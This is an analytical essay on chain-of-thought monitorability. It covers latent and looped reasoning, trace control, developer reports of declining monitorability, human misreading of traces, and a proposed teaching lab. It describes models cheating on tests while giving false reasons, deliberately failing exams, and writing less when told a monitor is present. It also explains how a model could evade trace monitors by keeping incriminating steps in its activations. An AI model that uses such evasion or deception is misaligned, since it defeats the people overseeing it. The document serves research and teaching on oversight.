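Korbak and colleagues call monitoring "imperfect" and write that monitorability may be "fragile" and "contingent" on current training. These are three different claims. Monitoring is imperfect if it misses cases now. Monitorability is contingent if it depends on conditions that could have been different, and fragile if an ordinary development decision could easily remove it.

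Something can be imperfect, contingent or fragile without having the other two properties. An airport metal detector is imperfect because it misses ceramic knives, but it isn't fragile, because it will work just as well next year. The side of the road a country drives on is contingent but not fragile, because changing it would be very expensive.

The claims also need different evidence. A monitor's score on one model can show that monitorability is imperfect. To show that it is contingent, researchers have to compare architectures or training methods, or prove something about them. To show that it is fragile, they have to find that it declines under changes developers actually make.

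### Three models with the same traces

Suppose three models attempt the same 1,000 programming tasks and write identical traces. In 20 of each model's traces, the model plans to cheat on the tests, and a monitor flags exactly those 20. Model A's developer never graded its traces. Model B's developer penalised any trace that mentioned cheating. Model C's developer never graded its traces either, but model C's architecture lets it carry out long plans in its activations.

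Let m be the share of cheating attempts in which the trace mentions the cheating. If the monitor flags f attempts, the number of cheating attempts it misses is

f × (1 − m) / m.

Suppose a monitor flags 20 attempts by model A and 20 by model B. If it catches 90% of model A's attempts, it misses about 2. If training has lowered that share to 25% for model B, it misses 60. The traces are the same in both cases, so nobody can work out from them what share the monitor catches.

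Model C may be as open as model A today, with an m of 0.9, but the two might differ on a harder task or when more is at stake. Model A has to write out any plan that takes long reasoning, though perhaps not in a form that a monitor would recognise. Model C tends to write its plans down but doesn't need to, so its m could fall a long way without making any task harder for it.

Knowing that model B was penalised for mentioning cheating doesn't tell us how often it cheats either. The penalty may have taught it to cheat less, in which case the 20 flagged attempts could be nearly all there are. Someone could check the programs for cheating directly, but some properties can't be checked that way, such as whether a model failed a test on purpose.

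An auditor would need information from outside the text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend giving qualified third parties the raw traces and the relevant details of a model's architecture, which would help to identify model C. Identifying model B would be harder. Davies and Bearman give low priority to disclosing the pressure that training puts on traces, because outsiders often can't verify it and developers regard their training methods as commercially sensitive. They do ask for faithfulness scores from before and after the later stages of training, and a sharp drop would be a clue.

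### Drift away from readable language

Reinforcement learning on outcomes doesn't reward a trace for being readable. Korbak and colleagues worry that, as developers use more of this training, models will lose the ordinary language they learned from human text. They cite earlier experiments in which language models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English.

Mild drift has already occurred in frontier models. Davies and Bearman cite work by Schoen and colleagues, who saw reasoning models use words in ways human readers find unnatural. They also cite a report in which OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' traces, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

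The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined GPT-6 Astra's raw traces before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI found the reasoning more compressed than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. AISI could still generally follow the reasoning, and it had only preliminary evidence that the text becomes less legible in later turns of a long task.

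No developer has reported a frontier model that reasons in a private code. OpenAI tested for this by asking Astra to solve maths problems secretly while it worked on software. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve the problems, and a monitor that saw the full record always noticed the secret work. This is good evidence against hidden reasoning of that length, but the monitor knew to look for irrelevant maths.

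### Latent reasoning

Every language model does some reasoning in its activations. Certain architectures let it do much more. In a looped Transformer, the software runs the same layers several times before the model writes a token. If it runs L layers T times, the effective depth is

L_eff = L × T.

Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192. Each loop passes its intermediate results to the next as vectors, so a reader never sees them. The design appeals to developers because it saves computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less.

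Kahn also reports that OpenAI used looping in part of Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Davies and Bearman still do not consider the report categorically confirmed. Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

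The experimental evidence on looping is mixed. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, varied the number of loops in two small Ouro models. On five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the right answer as a user's guess, and a monitor judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on it. When the 1.4-billion-parameter model was told to conceal what had influenced it, increasing the loops from four to eight lowered the monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score fell less on engineering questions, and the other five tasks showed weaker or different trends. The model's accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the drop.

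But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models are systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Eight loops is also twice Ouro's default. The results support the narrow claim that more hidden computation can make concealment easier on some tasks.

A more radical approach replaces the written steps with vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) finds that models trained this way aren't always less monitorable than models that write their steps. On maths problems, but not on question answering, training monitors on a translation of the hidden steps into words made up for the missing trace.

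A model of any architecture can also get better at reasoning without writing out its steps. AISI gave models competition maths problems to answer immediately, and measured each problem's difficulty by how long a person would need to solve it. The problems that models could solve half the time were 3.6 minutes long for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes long for Astra. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If its result is roughly right, Korbak and colleagues' first premise still holds but now applies to far fewer tasks.

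### Models that know someone is reading

A model that knows about monitoring threatens it only if the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought and uses that control to hide something. In the study that The Decoder covered, reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their traces, but Astra's control increased during this training. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about what to write in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else, it wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

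There is also some evidence that Astra uses this control without being asked. In one test, OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When the researchers told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, it wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that also had access to its actions still caught them all. In another test, where Astra deliberately did badly on an exam, telling it about the monitor made no clear difference. Researchers had ordered the misbehaviour in both tests, so neither shows what Astra would do if it chose to misbehave.

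OpenAI infers that the risk is mostly limited to harmful tasks that Astra can do without a trace, because Astra couldn't hide long reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post, disputes this. A task may require a trace even if the monitored property doesn't, so a model could write out the innocent parts and leave the incriminating step to its activations. OpenAI's test with hidden maths doesn't rule this out, because the secret itself required long reasoning.

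### What developers now report

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, states that its monitorability has decreased. The system card gives these comparisons:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of maths solved without a trace (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the trace followed, 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about the trace followed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
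| Deliberate failures on an exam that a trace monitor caught when the model had orders to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

In tests that didn't encourage Astra to evade monitoring, most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter traces, some empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. It remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions in which a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while the trace gave a reason that appeared independent of that opinion. Compared with results for Astra's predecessor, monitors given only the model's actions did better, but monitors given everything generally did worse.

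OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading of traces didn't cause the change, and quite confident that the architecture didn't cause the increase in control. In a statement quoted in the forum post, Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper, said a jump in intelligence likely caused the drop in monitorability. Guan and colleagues had warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that continued scaling alone might have this effect. If that is the explanation, a developer could follow all the advice about grading and architecture and still lose monitorability.

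The post questions whether capability explains the whole drop, because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested and reinforcement learning used to reduce control over the trace. It suggests other possible causes, including looping and training data that describes how companies monitor traces. Its writer would prefer OpenAI to be at fault, because OpenAI could then fix the problem, but nobody outside the company has the information to determine the cause. TNW (2026) notes that Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt, who now disagree publicly about Astra, both signed the 2025 paper.

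Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though the model's traces remain legible and it has no more control over them than Gemini 3.1 Pro does at equal length. Anthropic reports that, with the best prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control than Mythos Preview. The companies' definitions and tests differ, so these statements don't show which model is easiest to monitor. In Davies and Bearman's audit, which covers disclosures to mid-October 2026, all three companies fully report how much a trace adds to a monitor's performance. They only partly report the other four indicators, which are outside access, readability, faithfulness and detection.

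Both theory and experiments now support the claim that monitorability is contingent. The evidence that it is fragile is newer and comes mainly from one generation of models from one company, OpenAI, but the decline in monitorability was large and the company released the model anyway. OpenAI justifies the release on the grounds that alignment is "the primary lever" and monitoring is "an additional layer of protection".

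The two layers aren't fully independent. OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks. By the formula above, flags that depend on the trace would halve if the model misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved just as often but mentioned it half as much. OpenAI's production monitors also read actions, so the second explanation is less likely for conspicuous misbehaviour than for subtle misbehaviour.

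### Are mechanistic methods any safer?

Mechanistic methods have all three weaknesses too. They are imperfect because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, activations at one layer don't represent a model's whole reasoning process either. They are also contingent on access to the weights, which most outsiders lack, and on tools that remain valid as models grow. Looping, for instance, gives researchers more passes to interpret.

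Neel Nanda thinks interpretability will not reliably establish that a model isn't deceptive, and his view applies however much access researchers have. They would have to show that they hadn't missed a deceptive computation anywhere in the network, which they can't do with a tool that describes only some of the activations, with some error. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't think interpretability yet provides as much insight as traces do, so it asks developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, all else being equal. A policy researcher told Kahn that traces were one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

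A model can stop writing down its reasoning but still needs activations to compute anything. If model C plans in its activations and writes nothing about the plan, no trace monitor can recover it from the text, but a better mechanistic method might recover it from the activations. Researchers may still be unable to interpret those activations.

OpenAI is looking into alternatives for this reason, including activation monitoring. Korbak and colleagues hope that different layers of monitoring will fail in different cases, but if models do more latent reasoning, chain-of-thought and activation monitoring could both weaken at once. The chain of thought would contain less for a monitor to read, and researchers would have to find longer and more complicated computations in the activations.

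## What students get wrong when the two are taught as one

A student who has been taught that traces and activations are two layers of interpretability may not expect both to weaken at once. Teaching them under one heading could encourage several other mistakes, but the evidence on how common they are is indirect. It comes from a survey of researchers' papers and from experiments on how people read traces, none of which measured what students believe after an AI safety course.

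### What researchers claim for traces

Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers, using GPT-4o to identify which of each paper's claims would become false if someone proved that traces don't reflect the model's computation. They counted 217 papers with such claims. A paper didn't count if the proof would weaken only its prose. The share was about as high for autonomous robots (14 of 37 papers) as for medicine (14 of 35), and lower for law and finance (3 of 13). Another 152 papers presented traces to people as explanations without depending on them.

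The true number may be much lower. The researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand, without looking at GPT-4o's labels, and rejected ten that GPT-4o had counted. If the sample resembled the whole set, GPT-4o would have counted about 22 papers in it, so they rejected nearly half. Nine of the ten used traces inside a method, for instance as a reward signal, but made no claim about interpretability. Even if GPT-4o wrongly counted half of the 217, about one paper in ten would still depend on traces being faithful.

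The papers date from April 2024 to June 2025, just before Korbak and colleagues published their position paper, so researchers may have become more careful since. The survey also looked at 276 papers mainly about interpretability. Of these, 165 did not use traces, and only 20 used the trace itself as the means of interpretation. The mistake may therefore be more common among people who build systems with chain of thought than among interpretability specialists.

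### How people read traces

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influence later ones. They had two open-weight models solve easy school maths problems, then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted the deleted one as an influence. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which one of four candidate sentences had influenced a later one.

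The readers chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, nor did people who already knew about reasoning traces. Accuracy was 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on traces from Qwen3-32B.

In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was a sentence in which the model proposes to break the problem down step by step, though a reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the distance. The model could still find the distance in the question after the restatement was removed, but removing the proposal changed how it began its next sentence.

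The low scores therefore partly reflect how the test defines influence, and a reader could fail it while following the arithmetic perfectly. The distinction is still useful for students, because someone can understand every sentence in a trace without knowing which ones influenced the model.

Traces also affect whether people believe an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the question.

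| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% |
| The answer and the raw trace | 75% | 54% |
| The answer and a summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the raw reasoning trace accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. These results are milder than the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

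The participants also rated whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the argument for the answer helpful in 83% of cases and the raw trace in only 57%, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument after the answer was produced. They evidently credited the argument for being plausible, when they had been asked about the first model's process.

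Readers are also worse at noticing missing steps than other errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by a model about a picture and a short text, along with the model's reasoning. The researchers left the reasoning sound in some cases and deliberately damaged it in others. Readers reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction, 66% with an invented detail, and only 39% with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound cases, so some of the 39% may be false alarms. When the reasoning sounded confident, people found fewer errors but trusted it about as much.

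That is a bad sign for judging faithfulness by reading, because unfaithful traces often leave something out. The steps that Park and colleagues removed left gaps in the written argument, but a trace that omits a hint that influenced the model may have no gap to find.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes, who are probably the study participants most like students on a course. They judged GPT-5's reasoning in six layouts, with errors planted in some versions. The most popular layout set out a plan before carrying it out, but people located the planted error in only 57% of its faulty versions, compared with 95% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They also reported errors in 19% of its sound versions, compared with 8% for step-by-step reasoning. Each layout received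 at most 50 judgements, split between sound and faulty versions, so the gap in false alarms could come down to a few people. The gap in locating errors is harder to explain that way. A student's opinion that a trace was clear is therefore poor evidence that the student could check it.

### Mistakes about the text

These results and the evidence on traces suggest eight mistakes students are likely to make. A teacher can test for each with a short question.

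The most basic mistake is to assume that a readable trace shows how the model reached its answer. Students make it because each sentence makes sense and leads to the next. One counterexample is the cosine value that Claude 3.5 Haiku got by working backwards from a hint. Barez and colleagues describe a simpler case. A model wrote that 144 = 12 × 12 and concluded that the square root of 144 is 12. When researchers deleted the multiplication, the model still answered 12. A teacher could ask what the deletion shows. A good reply is that the model's answer didn't depend on the written step, though the step might still be accurate.

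Students who mostly use commercial products may also mistake a summary for the raw trace. If the summary contains no hesitation, they may conclude that the raw trace contained none, when the model that wrote the summary may have removed it. Readers may also respond differently to the two texts. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who thought they could solve a problem given time judged correctly 62% of the time with the raw trace and 52% with the summary. For people who said they knew the answer at once, the figures were 64% with the raw trace and 79% with the summary. These subgroups are small, but they give no reason to assume that a finding about one text holds for the other. To test for the mistake, a teacher could show students four tidy sentences of reasoning from an app, followed by a wrong answer, and ask whether the model noticed its error along the way. The correct response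 is that nobody can tell without knowing which model wrote the sentences and what was left out.

Once students learn that traces can be unfaithful, they may wrongly dismiss them as useless. A counterexample is the model that planned to cheat on its tests and gave a false reason, because its trace still exposed the cheating. A similar question could involve an agent that writes in its trace that it will delete a log file to save disk space. In experiments, it deletes only logs of its own errors, however much space is free. A supervisor could use the trace to stop the deletion but not to learn the motive.

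Unfaithful traces also differ in how easy they are to detect. Barez and colleagues explain that a reader can spot a silently corrected error from the text alone, but needs to change the prompt to expose a rationalised hint. A hidden shortcut may show only in the activations. A student who knows this can make use of an unfaithful trace instead of discarding it.

### Mistakes about a monitor's result

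When a monitor catches nearly every case, students may infer that researchers understand the behaviour. In the authority experiment by Li and colleagues, the monitor was right every time, but so was a rule that ignored the trace, and the search for a mechanism failed. A teacher could describe a monitor that reads traces and catches 95 of 100 programs that cheat by editing the test file. A script that only checks whether the test file has changed also catches 95. The monitor's score doesn't explain why the model cheats, and it is evidence of the trace's usefulness only if the monitor catches programs that the script misses, or catches them before the edit.

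The opposite mistake is to blame the trace when a monitor fails. Some students may even conclude that the trace "lied", which assumes an intention as well as a false statement. But in the experiment by Park and colleagues, 31% of readers failed to report a contradiction that was in the text. The jury that approved a false claim about null characters also had the information it needed to reject it.

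To address this mistake, a teacher could ask students for the easiest way to find out whether the trace or the monitor was at fault. One answer is to give the same material to an expert or a better monitor. If either finds the problem, the information was in the material. If both fail, the cause is still unknown, because the evidence may be absent from the trace or too hard for them to recognise.

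### Mistakes about models and training

Monitorability can change between models, as its decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows, but students can easily learn it as a fixed fact about language models. A good question describes a paper reporting that a monitor caught 90% of sabotage attempts by a model from 2025, and asks what would have to stay the same for the figure to apply to the next model. A full answer lists the monitor, its inputs, the kind of sabotage, the amount of work the model can do without writing, the model's control over what it writes, and the pressure that training puts on the chain of thought. A student who names only the monitor probably thinks monitorability is fixed.

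In the program-repair example, penalising bad traces made flags fall while cheating rose. Students who have studied machine learning may naturally suggest such a penalty, since lowering the reward for unwanted output is standard practice. A teacher could give them new figures, in which flags fall from 300 in 10,000 attempts to 30 after a developer penalises traces that mention cheating, and ask whether cheating has also fallen by 90%. It may have, but finding out requires checking the programs by a method that doesn't use the trace. It is also a mistake to conclude that grading traces always hides misbehaviour, since rewarding informative traces can keep a monitor accurate.

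The last mistake is to assume that two layers of "interpretability" fail independently. Suppose a trace monitor misses 10% of cheating attempts, and so does a probe. A student may multiply the two and conclude that both miss only 1%. In general, if the miss rates are a and b, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The chance that both methods miss an attempt equals the product of their miss rates only if ρ, the correlation between their misses, is zero. Suppose each method misses 100 of 1,000 attempts to cheat. In 50 of those attempts, the model cheats in an unfamiliar way that takes no written planning, and neither method can detect it. Each method also misses 50 of the other 950. Even if those other misses are independent, both methods miss about 53 attempts, rather than the ten that the product predicts.

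The two methods can share a weakness because of how researchers build them. Li and colleagues labelled the training data for their probes by applying rules to the model's written text. That suited their aim of finding out whether activations carry the content of the text. But if a developer trained a probe to detect cheating using examples that a trace monitor had labelled, the probe could learn to miss the same attempts the monitor missed. A teacher could give students the two miss rates and ask what else they would need to work out how often both methods miss the same attempt. They would need results from both methods on the same attempts, with labels from a third source.

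### A proposal for a laboratory session

Students could encounter several of these mistakes in a two-hour session using one model and one kind of hint. This proposed session has not been tested. It uses the hint, the patching method and the open-weight model, DeepSeek-14B, from Li and colleagues.

To prepare the material, the instructor runs 100 multiple-choice questions through the model, with and without a note that a Stanford professor endorses a particular wrong answer. Li and colleagues found that the note moved the model from the right answer to the endorsed one on 48 of 398 questions. At that rate, 100 questions would give about twelve switches. The instructor adds twelve cases in which the model did not switch and saves the activations from all the runs. The original experiments used a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A class with less memory could use a smaller model, after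 checking that the note still changes some of its answers.

Reading takes the first half hour. Half of the students get four cases with raw traces, and the other half get the same cases with only the question, the professor's choice and the model's final answer. Nobody knows in which cases the model switched its answer. Everyone guesses whether the professor's note changed the answer, and the students with traces also record whether the trace mentions the professor and whether it treats the professor's opinion as a reason. If both halves guess equally well, the traces didn't help students detect the influence, however informative they seemed. The class could then compare one raw trace with another model's summary of it and list what the summary left out.

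In the next half hour, students measure the effect of the note on a single question. They run the model 20 times with it and 20 times without it. Suppose the model picks the professor's option 14 times with the note and 3 times without. The difference is

14/20 − 3/20 = 0.55,

with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, which is a useful lesson in itself about small samples. By the reasoning that Bürger and colleagues applied to diagnoses, the note influenced at least about 11 of the 14 answers. If only 4 of those 14 traces present the professor's opinion as a reason, at most 4 of the 11 influenced answers come with a trace that discloses the influence.

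The students then turn to the activations. They patch activations from the run without the note into the run with it, one layer at a time, at the last position before the answer, and calculate the restoration score R. Suppose the model favours the right option by 2.0 without the note, and by −1.0 with it. If the patch brings the margin to 0.5,

R = (0.5 − (−1.0)) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.5.

They should repeat this on a case that didn't switch. The margin there might be 2.0 without the note and 1.8 with it. A patch that brings it to 1.9 also gives R = 0.5, but the margin has moved by only 0.1 instead of 1.5. Students who compare only the scores could mistake a trivial effect for a strong one. A patch from an unrelated question would be a further control.

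A class without time for patching could train a probe to detect whether the prompt contained the note. The probe will probably do well on both switched and unswitched cases, because the note is in the prompt either way. Students can then discuss why the probe's success doesn't show that the model used the note.

Each group spends the last half hour writing a licensing statement with Li and colleagues' template. Students have to propose a test for every link they only assumed. A typical group might be justified in claiming that the note changed answers on one question, but not that the trace shows how it did so.

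The instructor should grade how well the evidence supports the claims, not whether the patch succeeds. Li and colleagues never located the note's effect, so many students will fail to locate it too, but the lesson can still be worthwhile. *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, an instructor's post about Harvard's course, describes a similar format in which a group of students presents a small experiment at each lecture. That instructor had feared that the groups would have too little time to achieve anything, but was pleasantly surprised, and thought that dead ends may teach researchers more than finished results.

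The same post reports that one group exercise ran so long that the instructor had to postpone that day's experiment and skip some material. It would therefore be safer to split the session into two classes and cover activations in the second. Harvard's students also comment on the readings before class, and the instructor uses the comments to find out what confuses them. A teacher could post some of the eight questions alongside the readings, without using class time.

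The post reports impressions and no measurements of learning, so it can't show that experiments correct misconceptions. A teacher could test whether this session corrects them by asking the eight questions before and after it, with fresh examples the second time, and comparing the results with those of a class that only did the readings. The session doesn't cover training, but students could study it by recalculating the program-repair table with different rates of honest success, to see when penalising the trace reduces cheating and when it mostly hides the cheating.

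### Three places for the topic

Teaching traces as part of interpretability makes the session easy to run, because students who have just learned to patch activations already know why an intervention is better evidence than a correlation, and they can apply this to sentences in a trace. But it also invites them to treat the trace as an explanation, an assumption that Barez and colleagues criticise published papers for making. An interpretability unit may also leave out false alarms, baselines and the effects of grading traces, which students need to understand to judge a monitor.

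Those subjects come up naturally when monitoring is taught under oversight, because a supervisor wants to know what the monitor catches, how many false alarms it raises, and whether training has changed what the trace reveals. This placement should help most with the mistakes about monitors and training. But students may never learn how to compare a trace with the computation behind it. They might then decide that faithfulness doesn't matter for safety, although a supervisor sometimes needs to know why a model acted. If probes stay in another unit, students also have less reason to ask whether a probe and a trace monitor would miss the same cases.

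A separate unit would leave room to teach visibility, faithfulness, monitorability and localizability one at a time. But class time is limited. The Harvard instructor calls that course a "tasting menu" and acknowledges that many of its topics deserve their own course, so a new unit would have to displace something. A separate unit could also make traces seem separate from both neighbouring subjects, even though resampling a sentence and patching an activation follow the same experimental logic.

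Any separation of the two also risks losing the comparison between text and activations. In the laboratory session, students can see that a trace doesn't mention the professor, show by measurement that the professor's opinion still changed the answer, and then find that they can't locate the effect inside the model. The connection would be harder to see if they read about the first two results in one month and the third in another.

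For a general course of ten or fifteen weeks, it is probably best to teach interpretability first, then put the main readings on monitoring and the laboratory session in the oversight unit. Students would then already have the tools for the patching step, and would use them to question a monitor's evidence. This recommendation rests on a judgement about which mistakes matter most, and it suits courses mainly concerned with supervising AI systems. A seminar devoted to interpretability could reasonably keep teaching traces as part of that subject if it adds an exercise in scoring a monitor. A longer programme could have time for the separate unit, with the laboratory session linking it to the other two.
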